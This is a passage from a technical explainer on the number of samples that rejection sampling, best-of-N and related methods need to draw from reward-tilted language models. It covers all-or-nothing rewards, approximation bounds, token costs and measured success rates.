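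The first standard deviation of improvement multiplies the number of proposals by 90, the second by 33 and the third by 12. The factor falls because the gap that sets the slope is closing. The worst-case reasoning treats every output as average and gives exp(15), or 3.3 million proposals, for all three, which is 90 times too many.

The acceptance rate depends heavily on the maximum reward, even though the sampler hardly ever draws an output that reaches it. If the cut-off is at 6 standard deviations instead of 5, the same tilt takes about 730,000 proposals, 20 times as many. The newly allowed outputs make up about 2 percent of the tilted distribution but less than one in three million prior outputs. The sampler has to reject ordinary outputs more often so that these rare ones appear in the right proportion.

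### Longer outputs

The normal example has one reward for the whole output and no mention of its length. Now suppose that the reward is a sum of contributions from H tokens, each depending only on its own token, and that the tokens are independent under the prior. The top reward is then the sum of the highest contributions, and exp(−beta × gap) is a product with one factor per token. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages:

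a = a1 × a2 × … × aH

Here a1 is the acceptance rate for the first token's contribution alone, and so on. If all the tokens are alike, −log a is H times its value for one token, so the acceptance rate falls exponentially with length at a fixed beta. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general form of this problem, the curse of dimensionality, in which the density ratio often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

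Rohatgi and colleagues use an example in which each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If every 1 adds one unit of reward and beta is 1, each token multiplies the acceptance rate by (1 + exp(−1))/2, or 0.684. The table compares this summed reward with an averaged one, the share of tokens that are 1, at a beta of 10.

| Tokens | Proposals, summed reward, beta 1 | Share of 1s | Proposals, averaged reward, beta 10 | Share of 1s |
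|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 73.1% | 45 | 73.1% |
| 100 | 3 × 10^16 | 73.1% | 131 | 52.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^165 | 73.1% | 147 | 50.2% |

Averaging the reward over tokens keeps the expected number of proposals at or below exp(5), about 148, but the tilt has less effect as the output gets longer. At 1,000 tokens, the accepted outputs are almost indistinguishable from the prior's. The logarithm of that bound, 5 nats, also limits the KL divergence from the prior, and spread over 1,000 tokens it allows very little change in each. To keep the share of 1s at 73 percent, beta has to grow in proportion to the length, and the number of proposals then grows exponentially again. Rohatgi and colleagues make that choice in their example by setting the KL coefficient to 1/H, which makes the averaged reward at inverse temperature H identical to the summed reward at 1.

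The limit p can shrink in the same way. In another of their examples, each token is one of three equally likely letters, and the text must avoid one of them. A proposal of H tokens passes with probability (2/3)^H, so a text of 100 tokens takes about 4 × 10^17 proposals, even though no single token's probability needs to rise by more than a factor of 1.5. They observe that per-token density ratios of at most 2 still allow a ratio of 2^H for the whole sequence. Testing each token separately would avoid multiplying these ratios, but it needs a value function.

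Independence is a strong assumption for text. If half of the prior's outputs were all 1s and half were all 0s, the summed reward would keep the same range and mean, but at least half of all proposals would be accepted at any length. The number of proposals needed grows exponentially with length when quality varies separately in many places, as in a long proof whose steps can each go wrong. Fewer are needed when an output tends to be good or bad throughout.

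## Why do rare, all-or-nothing rewards make rejection sampling impractical?

A needle reward gives 1 to a small set of outputs, the successes, and 0 to everything else. A program that checks whether a proof is valid assigns rewards this way. Let p be the prior's total probability of producing a success. Rejection sampling needs 1/p proposals on average for each success, whatever the inverse temperature beta, so it takes a lot of compute when p is tiny.

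### Acceptance and success as beta grows

The top reward is 1, so a success has no gap and always passes the acceptance test. A failure has a gap of 1 and passes with probability exp(−beta). Averaging over the prior gives the acceptance rate:

a = p + (1 − p) exp(−beta)

The first term comes from successes, so the share of accepted outputs that succeed is

s = p / a

The table gives both quantities for p = one in a million.

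| Beta | Acceptance rate, a | Proposals per accepted output | Share that succeed, s | Proposals per accepted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 0.00674 | 148 | 0.015% | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000464 | 21,552 | 2.2% | 1,000,000 |
| 13.8 | 0.00000202 | 496,000 | 49.6% | 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 0.00000100 | 998,000 | 99.8% | 1,000,000 |

At low beta, almost all the outputs the sampler accepts are failures that passed by chance. The acceptance rate a is then close to exp(−beta), the lowest possible for a reward between 0 and 1. At beta = log(1/p), which is 13.8 here, exp(−beta) equals p. Successes and failures then contribute almost equally to a, so a is about 2p and about half of the accepted outputs are successes. As beta increases further, the sampler rarely accepts failures, and a approaches p.

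As beta increases, the target changes abruptly from mostly failures to mostly successes. Tilting multiplies the odds of success by exp(beta), so for p = one in a million, the success share rises from 10 to 90 percent as beta goes from 11.6 to 16.0. That interval is 4.4 wide for any small p, and a smaller p only moves it up. For p = one in a billion, it is centred on 20.7. Someone who picks beta without knowing p will therefore usually get a target that almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

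Exact sampling is especially inefficient just below the threshold. At beta 10, getting one accepted output takes 21,552 proposals on average, and that output is still a failure 98 percent of the time. The total variation distance between the tilted distribution and the prior is s − p, or about 0.02, so returning the first proposal untested would be nearly as accurate.

### Every success takes 1/p proposals

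The last column of the table doesn't change because beta cancels. An accepted output takes 1/a proposals on average, and a success takes 1/s accepted outputs, so the number of proposals per accepted success is

(1/a) × (1/s) = (1/a) × (a/p) = 1/p

As in the three-output example, raising beta rejects more failures but no more successes. A user who wants only successes can therefore set beta to infinity, which rejects every failure, without having to draw more samples per success.

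With a graded reward, a lower beta at least yields outputs of intermediate quality. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, tilted a 33-million-parameter story-writing model towards toxic text. Their reward was a classifier's log probability that a story is toxic. At beta 1, rejection sampling accepted 0.99 percent of stories, and these had a mean toxicity of 0.38, compared with 0.01 for the untilted model. At beta 10, it accepted 0.06 percent, with a mean toxicity of 0.91.

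Many of the additional stories accepted at beta 1 are somewhat toxic, which may be enough for some purposes, but the additional outputs accepted under a needle reward all have a reward of zero.

### Why no selection rule does better

Perhaps a cleverer way of choosing among the proposals would help. Block and Polyanskiy define a selection rule as any procedure that looks at N independent draws and picks one of them, in any way at all. The definition covers best-of-N, rejection sampling with a limit of N proposals, and rules that compare the draws with each other. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* measures cost in a similar setting, by the number of draws, and lets the algorithm see each draw's prior probability as well as its reward. However a rule uses this information, it obeys the limit

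probability of returning a success ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

A rule can pick a success only if the N draws contain one. The draws are independent and each fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because the probability that at least one of N events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

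The proof doesn't depend on how the rule chooses among the draws, so the limit applies even to a rule that always picks a success when there is one. Such a rule exactly reaches the first bound. If p is one in a million, its chance of success is 0.1 percent after 1,000 draws and 63 percent after a million. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3 million draws.

Ordinary rejection sampling doesn't fix N in advance, but a similar limit applies to it. If the decision to stop depends only on the draws so far, the expected number of successes drawn is p times the expected number of draws, a result known as Wald's identity. The chance of returning a success can't be greater than the expected number of successes drawn, so

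probability of returning a success ≤ p × expected number of draws

Rejection sampling meets this limit exactly at every beta, because it makes 1/a draws on average and returns a success with probability p/a. It stops at the first success it draws, so it never discards one. A better acceptance test therefore can't reduce the average number of draws, which depends on the prior and the reward.

### What a failure reveals

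Rejection sampling makes each draw independently of the earlier ones. A method that learned from its failures would gain little under a needle reward, because each failure rules out only the output that failed. For example, two needle rewards with different success sets both return zero for every draw outside those sets, so no method can tell from such draws which of the two rewards applies.

Ruling out individual outputs after they fail helps little. Suppose the prior is uniform over a million outputs and exactly one of them succeeds. Independent draws take a million attempts on average, and a method that never repeated a failure would still take about 500,000. The saving is even smaller for long texts, where each output is so improbable that repeats hardly ever occur.

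A graded reward can help a sampler find the excellent output. In the three-output example, the good output has a reward of 0.5 and begins with "If", as does the excellent one, so finding the good output would be a reason to try "If" again. A needle reward would remove that reason by giving the good output a reward of 0, the same as the ordinary one.

Training methods run into the same difficulty. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 20,830 maths problems that it rarely solved. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same problem. Each group had four answers, and at the start all four were wrong in 85 to 97 percent of groups. Those four answers have the same reward, so comparing them gives no reason to favour any of them.

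The model answered 3.6 percent of attempts on these problems correctly. If all the problems were equally hard, then by the formula (1 − p)^N, 86 percent of groups of four attempts would be all wrong. Differences in difficulty raise that share, because the model almost always gets all four attempts wrong on the hardest problems.

### How p shrinks with length

The simplest needle is a required string. If the output has to match a string of H tokens exactly, and the prior gives each token probability q after the ones before it, then

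p = q^H

The table shows how long the string can be before p falls to one in a million.

| Probability per token, q | Tokens until p is one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,375 |
| 0.9 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6 |

At q = 0.9, every 22 additional tokens multiply the expected number of samples needed by about ten. The beta at which half of the accepted outputs succeed is log(1/p), or H log(1/q), so it grows only linearly with length. A moderate beta can therefore define a target that favours a long string, even though rejection sampling from that target takes impractically many samples.

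Real strings are often easier to sample than arbitrary ones because their earlier words make the later ones more likely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how often several of Alibaba's open Qwen models produced one 14-word film quote. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.52 percent of samples and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B in 0.48 percent. If every word in the quote were equally likely, these rates would correspond to about 79 and 68 percent per word. Over 14 words, that difference makes the quote about seven times rarer for the smaller model. A random 14-word string whose words each had a probability of 1 percent would have p = 10^−28.

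Qwen3-8B never produced the quote in 10,000 samples, which is consistent with a p of either one in ten thousand or one in a trillion.

The value of p depends on how much of the output the reward constrains, so p needn't be small even when every individual output is improbable. Suppose an output has 100 tokens, with ten equally likely possibilities for each. Every output then has a probability of 10^−100. If the reward requires one exact string, p is also 10^−100. But if it requires only a particular last token, 10^99 outputs succeed and p is 0.1.

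A maths problem with a numerical answer is more like the last-token case, because many derivations can lead to the right number, each with a tiny probability. Clay and colleagues also gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a competition problem whose answer is 117, and the model got it right in about 4 percent of 128 attempts.

The success rate p also depends on how success is defined. When *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* scored its model's answers with a checker that required a fixed format, 3.5 percent passed, but 43.4 percent of the same answers were correct when judged by meaning. If the format doesn't matter to the user, a more lenient checker is the easiest way to raise p, as long as it doesn't also accept wrong answers.

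### The cost in tokens and money

The expected cost of one success is the cost of one output divided by p. If p is one in a million and each output is 1,000 tokens, a success takes a billion output tokens on average. That would cost about $20,000 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is priced at $20 per million output tokens according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's cheaper Opus arrives weeks before its IPO*. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5*, which covers models released up to 9 November 2026, lists the same price.

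The cost also varies from run to run. Half of all runs would cost less than about $14,000, but one in twenty would cost more than $60,000. If p were one in a billion, the average cost would be $20 million.

Journal du Net's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* gives prices for several models, which the table converts at the same p and output length.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Average cost of one success |
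|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $50,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $20,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | $500 |

The table holds p fixed, but a weaker model will often have a lower p. Haiku is 40 times cheaper than Opus, so it is the better choice only if its p is more than a fortieth of Opus's. For a required string of 131 tokens, lowering the probability per token from 0.9 to 0.875 cancels the price advantage.

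Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same work. In Journal du Net's tests on four business tasks, models in the same price range differed in cost by up to a factor of eight. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 tokens in all, the Opus figure rises to $200,000.

The user also pays to send the prompt with every proposal. At Opus's input price of $4 per million tokens, sending a 1,000-token prompt a million times adds $4,000, or $200 if every request can read it from the provider's cache at a lower price.

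Computing the rewards may cost more than generating the text. If one output in a million succeeds, a check that costs one cent adds $10,000 per success. A person who spent a minute checking each output would need about eight working years, on average, to find one success. The check also has to be extremely reliable, since wrongly passing one failure in a million would make about half of the apparent successes false.

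Waiting time is the easiest part to reduce. Journal du Net gives a speed of 107 tokens per second for Opus 5.5, so a single stream would take 108 days to generate a billion tokens. A thousand parallel streams would take under three hours and cost the same.

### What would break the argument

The argument applies when the draws come from a fixed prior with a small p and the method has to return one of them. A better prompt or model can raise p by changing the prior. If a new prompt raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average cost falls from $20,000 to $20.

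Fine-tuning can change p even more. When Clay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on data in which a fifth of the examples were the film quote, its success rate went from zero in 10,000 samples to 42.8 percent. But training on the quote requires already having it, so this method can't find a rewarded output that nobody has seen.

A new prior also changes the tilted distribution. To keep sampling from the original tilted distribution, the acceptance test has to include the ratio of each output's old probability to its new one. Kim, Nam and Lee make this correction when they replace their base model with an improved version. The correction is unnecessary when a single string is required, because only one output can succeed.

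Partial credit can also help when exact successes are rare. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, which had an initial success rate of 0.48 percent, with two rewards. One gave credit only for the exact quote. The other used edit distance, the number of single-character or single-token changes needed to turn one string into another, so that near misses scored better than unrelated text. With partial credit, the success rate rose to nearly 50 percent. Clay and colleagues write that training with the all-or-nothing reward "failed entirely", but their results table lists a final rate of 10 percent.

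Rejection sampling can't benefit from partial credit in this way. Complete successes still occur with probability p, and the Np limit holds whatever the near misses score. Partial credit reduces the number of samples needed for a success only if the method uses it to change later proposals, as training does. For the competition problem, Clay and colleagues credited five intermediate steps of the known solution, and the success rate reached 92 percent, compared with 10 percent for the all-or-nothing reward. They describe this setup as idealised, and such a reward would be much harder to write for a problem that nobody has solved. A proof checker that reports which line is wrong offers a more practical kind of partial credit, because it gives more information than a score of zero.

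The third approach is to work with partial outputs. For the required string of 131 tokens with q = 0.9, a sampler that abandons each proposal at the first wrong token generates an average of about 10 tokens per proposal instead of 131. It still needs a million proposals, so this saves only a factor of 13. If the sampler instead redraws the wrong token and keeps everything before it, it generates about 146 tokens to produce the whole string.

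The second procedure avoids the Np limit because it doesn't choose among independent complete outputs. But it requires a way to tell, after every token, whether success is still possible. This is easy when the reward requires a known string, but then the string can be written down without sampling. For most rewards it is hard, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that sampling from the tilted model can be computationally intractable without further information.

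## Do approximate sampling and best-of-N cost less?

With a graded reward, approximate sampling and best-of-N can both need far fewer proposals than exact rejection sampling. An exact sampler makes most of its proposals to get the frequency of the very best outputs right, so a user who tolerates a small error in that frequency, or who wants only one good output, can skip most of them. With a needle reward, both methods need almost as many proposals as exact sampling.

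### Allowing a small error

Total variation distance, which Eikema and colleagues used to measure the harm from a low bound, can also be defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a sampler is within 0.05 of the tilted distribution, its probability of returning any kind of output, such as a correct proof or a rude reply, is within 5 percentage points of the tilted distribution's.

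Block and Polyanskiy study how many independent draws a selection rule needs to come within a given distance of a target distribution. Their method sets a limit M on the density ratio, discards every draw whose ratio exceeds M, and runs ordinary rejection sampling on the rest. The sampler misses the probability that the target gives to the discarded outputs, and it needs about M × log(1/error) draws to make the chance of accepting nothing small enough. The number of draws needed therefore depends on how much of the target's probability lies above M, not on the largest ratio of any output.

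For a tilted model the ratio is exp(beta r)/Z, so a limit on the ratio is a limit on the reward. Eikema and colleagues' sampler works the same way, except that it always accepts outputs above the limit instead of discarding them, which gives a smaller error for the same M.

Reaching a given error also takes a minimum number of draws. The Np limit applies to each output separately, so no selection rule can raise an output's probability by more than a factor of N, as Block and Polyanskiy prove. If the target gives an output more than N times its prior probability, the rule can't supply the excess. The smallest possible error is the sum of this excess over all outputs. For a rule that chooses when to stop, N is again the average number of draws.

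The table applies this to the normally distributed rewards from earlier, tilted so that their mean rises by about 3 standard deviations. It gives the smallest average number of draws for each permitted error.

| Highest possible reward | Exact sample | Error of 1% | Error of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 37,000 | 12,600 | 3,400 |
| 6 standard deviations | 730,000 | 40,000 | 5,500 |
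| No limit | impossible | 46,000 | 5,700 |

Accepting everything above a suitable limit takes at most about 5 percent more draws than these minimums. When the highest reward rises from 5 to 6 standard deviations, a sample with a 5 percent error takes only about 60 percent more draws, while an exact sample takes 20 times as many.

### What a divergence guarantees

The full spread of density ratios is rarely known for a language model, so Block and Polyanskiy also bound the number of draws needed using a single divergence. One choice is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (density ratio − 1)² under the prior, or equivalently the average density ratio under the target, minus one. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the density ratio exceeds M with probability at most (chi-squared + 1)/M under the target.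 Roughly (chi-squared)/error draws are therefore enough, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

For the KL divergence, Markov's inequality applied to the logarithm of the ratio gives an M of roughly exp(KL/error), with a small correction because the logarithm can be negative.

These guarantees can be very loose. For normally distributed rewards with no upper limit, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 8,100. At an error of 5 percent, the chi-squared formula gives about 160,000 draws and the KL formula gives exp(90), or about 10^39, while the table's minimum is 5,700.

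Block and Polyanskiy nevertheless prove matching lower bounds. For any permitted error up to a quarter, some prior and target with the allowed divergence require about as many draws as the upper bound, whatever the selection rule. The divergence alone therefore can't give a much better guarantee, though a particular prior and target may need far fewer draws. The bounds match only up to constants, which matter a great deal under KL because they sit in the exponent. The upper bound contains exp(4 KL/error) and the lower bound exp(KL/(2 × error)), so the first term is the eighth power of the second.

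The prior and target in this lower bound change with the permitted error. A second theorem gives a slightly weaker bound that holds for one fixed prior and target at all sufficiently large N.

The hard case in the proof is a rare success. For N draws and a permitted error e, the prior produces a success with probability e/N, while the target produces one with probability 2e. The N draws contain a success with probability at most e, so any rule for choosing among them returns a success with probability at least e below the target's.

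### Why estimating Z takes more draws

*Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) shows that, with draws from the prior, sampling from the tilted model is easier than computing its partition function Z, even though Z appears in the model's formula.

The simplest estimate of Z is the average of exp(beta r) over N draws. Its typical relative error is the square root of (chi-squared)/N, so a relative error of e takes about (chi-squared)/e² draws. Block and Shetty take the median of several such averages, which makes the estimate less sensitive to a few huge values. They give guarantees even when the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

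If one draw in ten succeeds and beta is very large, a tilted sample is the first success, which takes 10 draws on average. Estimating Z then amounts to estimating the success probability. Among 90,000 draws, about 9,000 succeed, give or take 90, so the estimate has a relative error of 1 percent but takes 9,000 times as many draws as one sample.

In general, sampling needs only one limit M above which the target has little probability. Estimating Z to within e requires the target's probability above the limit, averaged over all limits from 0 to M, to be of order e, and then takes about M/e draws. This average can't shrink faster than 1/M, so the number of draws grows at least as fast as 1/e², however well behaved the rewards are. The lower bounds are again for the worst case.

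Block and Polyanskiy assume that the sampler knows the exact density ratio, which for a tilted model includes Z. Block and Shetty remove this assumption by using a different algorithm, A* sampling, so a user who only wants samples doesn't need to estimate Z first.

Estimates of Z can also fail without warning. If p is one in a million and beta is 20, Z is about 486. A thousand draws will almost always all have zero reward, so the estimate will be exactly 1, with no variation among the draws to reveal the error.

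### How close is best-of-N to the tilted distribution?

Best-of-N returns an output with reward r(y) when all N draws have rewards of at most r(y) and not all of them have lower ones. Let F(y) be the prior probability of a reward at most r(y), and F⁻(y) the probability of a strictly lower reward. If no two outputs have the same reward, then as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove,

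probability of returning y = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The table compares best-of-N with the tilted distribution in the three-output example, choosing N so that the mean rewards agree.

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Excellent | Mean reward | KL | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, beta 5 | 0.399 | 0.535 | 0.066 | 0.333 | 0.85 | 66 on average |
| Best of 10 | 0.349 | 0.641 | 0.010 | 0.331 | 0.89 | 10 |
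| Tilted, beta 10 | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 | 0.781 | 4.18 | 585 on average |
| Best of 825 | 0.000 | 0.438 | 0.562 | 0.781 | 4.21 | 825 |

At beta 5, best-of-10 earns nearly the same reward as the exact sampler, at nearly the same KL divergence, with less than a sixth of the draws. It does this by returning the excellent output much less often and the good one more often. At beta 10, most of the reward comes from the excellent output, and best-of-N needs more draws than the exact sampler.

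The two methods resemble each other for a reason. Suppose that rewards vary continuously, and let u be the share of prior outputs that an output beats. Under best-of-N, u has density

N u^(N−1) = N exp((N − 1) log u)

This is exactly a tilted distribution, with reward log u and inverse temperature N − 1. Best-of-N therefore makes an optimal trade-off for that reward, which depends only on how outputs rank. The original tilt also depends on how much better one output is than another. Wang and colleagues review theory showing that best-of-N approaches the original tilted distribution asymptotically under simplifying assumptions but need not approximate it at finite N.

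The density also gives the KL divergence from the prior. Its average logarithm is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u, which is −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Many papers use this formula for any language model, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound when there are finitely many outputs. It is accurate when N draws rarely contain the same output twice, but too high once N is large enough for the draws to include the top output repeatedly. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For best-of-10 and best-of-825 in the table, the formula gives 1.40 and 5.72 nats, while the true divergences are 0.89 and 4.21.

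### Soft best-of-N

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, modify the final choice so that it depends on beta. Their method draws N outputs from the prior and returns the i-th with probability

exp(beta r_i) / (exp(beta r_1) + … + exp(beta r_N))

At beta = 0 every draw has the same chance, which reproduces the prior. As beta grows without limit, the method turns into best-of-N. For a fixed beta, it approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, and it needs neither Z nor the highest reward. (The paper writes lambda for the temperature, 1/beta.)

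Verdun and colleagues bound the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the sampler's by log(1 + C/N), which is at most C/N. The constant C is the variance of exp(beta r) under the prior divided by Z², which is the chi-squared divergence. In the three-output example, C is 6.4 at beta 5 and 343 at beta 10. Reducing the bound to 0.1 nats takes 61 draws at beta 5, about as many as exact sampling, and about 3,300 at beta 10, where exact sampling takes 585.

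They also claim a matching lower bound, that the total variation distance can't shrink faster than 1/√N. A small example contradicts this. Take two equally likely outputs for which exp(beta r) is 1 and 3, so the better one has a tilted probability of 0.75. Soft best-of-N returns it with probability 0.5, 0.625 and 0.694 for N = 1, 2 and 4. The distance therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.125 to 0.056, and for large N it is close to 0.19/N. The upper bound still holds, but it is loose when N is large.

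A large beta can make C enormous. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues show that C is at most sinh²(beta/2), which is close to exp(beta)/4, or about 5,500 at beta 10 and 120 million at beta 20. A needle reaches this bound at the beta where half of exact samples succeed. If beta keeps growing while p stays fixed, C approaches 1/p − 1, or about a million for p at one in a million. In that case, a 1/N convergence rate guarantees little until N is in the millions.

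Their guarantee for the mean reward has a similar constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N loses at most a fraction K/(K + N) of the tilted model's mean reward, where K = exp(beta)/Z − 1. If some output reaches a reward of 1, K is one less than the expected number of proposals for exact rejection sampling. At beta = 10 in the example, 585 draws guarantee only half of the tilted model's mean reward.

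### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and beta. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method with one. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean mu, adds one, and runs best-of-N with the result. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the returned reward u has density

(mu u + 1) exp(mu (u − 1))

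A tilted distribution over the same rewards has a density proportional to exp(beta u), so best-of-Poisson differs from it mainly by the slowly changing factor mu u + 1. Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that, at equal mean reward, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the prior exceeds the tilted distribution's by at most 0.007 nats.

Best-of-Poisson saves few draws over exact sampling, however, because evenly spread rewards are an easy case for rejection sampling too. With mu = 9, best-of-Poisson averages 10 draws and a mean reward of 0.901, while exact rejection sampling at beta 10 averages 10 proposals and a mean reward of 0.900. The practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is that it needs only a ranking of the draws.

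Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming evenly distributed rewards loses little generality, because you can replace each reward with its rank among the prior's outputs. But this changes the target, because the tilt then depends on ranks, and a large reward gap between two neighbouring outputs no longer matters. Ranking also can't spread a needle's two reward levels evenly between 0 and 1.

### Graded rewards and needles compared

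The next table compares the normal example, whose highest reward is 5 standard deviations, to a needle with p at one in a million and beta at 20.

| Goal | Draws, normal rewards | Draws, needle |
|---|---|---|
| One exact tilted sample, on average | 37,000 | 998,000 |
| One sample with a 5% error, on average | 3,400 | 948,000 |
| One output 3 standard deviations up, or one success, on average | 740 | 1,000,000 |
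| The tilted mean reward, by best-of-N | 370 | 6,200,000 |

When rewards are normally distributed, best-of-370 matches the tilted distribution's mean reward with a hundredth of the exact sampler's compute. Its KL divergence from the prior is slightly higher, at 4.9 nats compared with 4.4 for the tilted distribution. Only 1.2 percent of its outputs have rewards more than 4 standard deviations above the prior's mean, compared with about 14 percent of tilted samples.

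The third row doesn't involve the tilted distribution. An output at least 3 standard deviations above the mean has a prior probability of 0.00135, so it takes about 740 draws on average to get one. This is the relevant number for a user who wants a single good answer. The exact sampler needs 37,000 proposals because it has to match the tilted distribution, which this user doesn't need.

None of this helps much with the needle, because the target is almost entirely successes and the average number of draws limits how often any method can return a success. Permitting a 5 percent error saves about 5 percent of the draws, and permitting 20 percent saves about 20 percent. Best-of-N does even worse because its fixed N makes it keep drawing after it has found a success. It needs about 3 million draws for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and 6.2 million to match the tilted model's 99.8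 percent.

### Stopping early

A user can avoid those extra draws by deciding when to stop as the rewards come in. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N* treats this decision as a version of Pandora's Box, a problem from economics in which a searcher pays to open boxes with random prizes and keeps the best prize.

 

If the reward distribution is known, the best rule is to stop at the first reward above a fixed threshold, set so that the expected gain from one more draw equals the penalty for making it. In the normal example, stopping at the first output at least 3 standard deviations above the mean takes 740 draws on average and gives a mean reward of 3.28. Best-of-N with a fixed N needs about 1,150 draws to reach the same mean reward, so stopping early saves roughly a third of the draws.

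In practice, the stopping rule has to estimate each prompt's reward distribution during sampling. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) reports that, on two preference datasets, such a rule achieved the same reward as best-of-N with a fixed N while using 15 to 35 percent fewer generations on average.

Drawing one output at a time is slow, since the draws could run in parallel. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, therefore allow at most two batches. Their rule looks at the best reward in the first batch and at how long the batch took, then decides whether a second is worthwhile and how large to make it. For continuous rewards the expected gain has a simple formula. If the best response so far beats a share u of the prior's outputs, n more draws raise that share on average by

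(1 − u) − (1 − u^(n+1)) / (n + 1)

When u is 95 percent, 16 more draws add 1.6 percentage points. In simulations, the rule matched best-of-N's reward with a lower combined total of generations and waiting time.

Jacobson and colleagues note that the formula doesn't apply to pass-or-fail rewards. For a needle with known p, the calculation is simpler. Each draw has an expected gain of p until the first success, and no gain afterward. If the penalty per draw, in units of reward, is less than p, the best rule is to continue until a success appears. Otherwise, it is best not to start. Stopping at the first success, instead of always making 3 million draws, cuts the average to 950,000 draws for the same 95 percent chance of success. That is still 0.95/p, the lowest average possible for any rule with that chance.

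## How rare are high-reward outputs from actual language models?

The one-in-a-million success probability p in the needle example was an assumption. Measured success probabilities range from nearly 1 to values too small to detect, often for the same model on the same set of tasks. If a program can check the outputs, the simplest way to estimate p is to draw many outputs for a prompt and count the successes. If none of n draws succeeds, the count gives only an upper limit on p, which is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, because a larger p would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time.

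### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made such counts for the open models of the time in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 independent answers per problem for 128 school-level problems from GSM8K, 128 harder ones from MATH, 130 that ask for a proof in the formal language Lean, and programming-contest problems from CodeContests. They graded the programs with test cases, the proofs with Lean's checker, and the other answers by comparison with the known final answer. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, they stopped at 250 attempts per issue because each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code.

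They report coverage, the share of problems with at least one success in k attempts. If a problem has C successes among N draws, a random selection of k of those draws contains no success with probability

(N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

Coverage at k is one minus the average of this over all problems. The formula uses every draw, but it can't estimate coverage beyond N attempts.

The last column of the table gives the coverage that would result if every problem were equally hard, with p equal to the average success rate in one attempt.

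| Model and task | One attempt | Attempts | Coverage | Coverage if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | 100% |

Actual coverage is far lower, so a few problems must account for most of the successes while many others have a p well below the average. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9 percent of the MATH problems within 100 attempts and all but 2 of the 128 within 10,000. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

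Some of these successes are probably luck. A model with 160 million parameters can reach a short numerical answer through invalid reasoning, and on MATH only the answer counts. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in over 90 percent, but they didn't check Pythia's answers this way. Checkers also reject good answers. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems with known Python solutions, the tests fail at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. The only GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer key.

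### Why the unsolved share falls so slowly

For any single task, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this task by task in the Pythia data on MATH. Averaged over tasks, the failure rate falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of k, because p is spread over many orders of magnitude near zero.

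Suppose that the density of p across tasks behaves like C p^(b−1) when p is small, for some positive b and C. Then for large k

share unsolved = average over tasks of (1 − p)^k

≈ integral of C p^(b−1) exp(−kp) dp

= C Γ(b) k^(−b)

The second line follows because only tasks with small p are still unsolved after many attempts, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to exp(−kp). Substituting x = kp takes a factor k^(−b) out of the integral and leaves Γ(b), the gamma function, which doesn't depend on k. More roughly, k attempts solve most tasks with p above 1/k and few of those below, so the unsolved share is about the share of tasks with p below 1/k.

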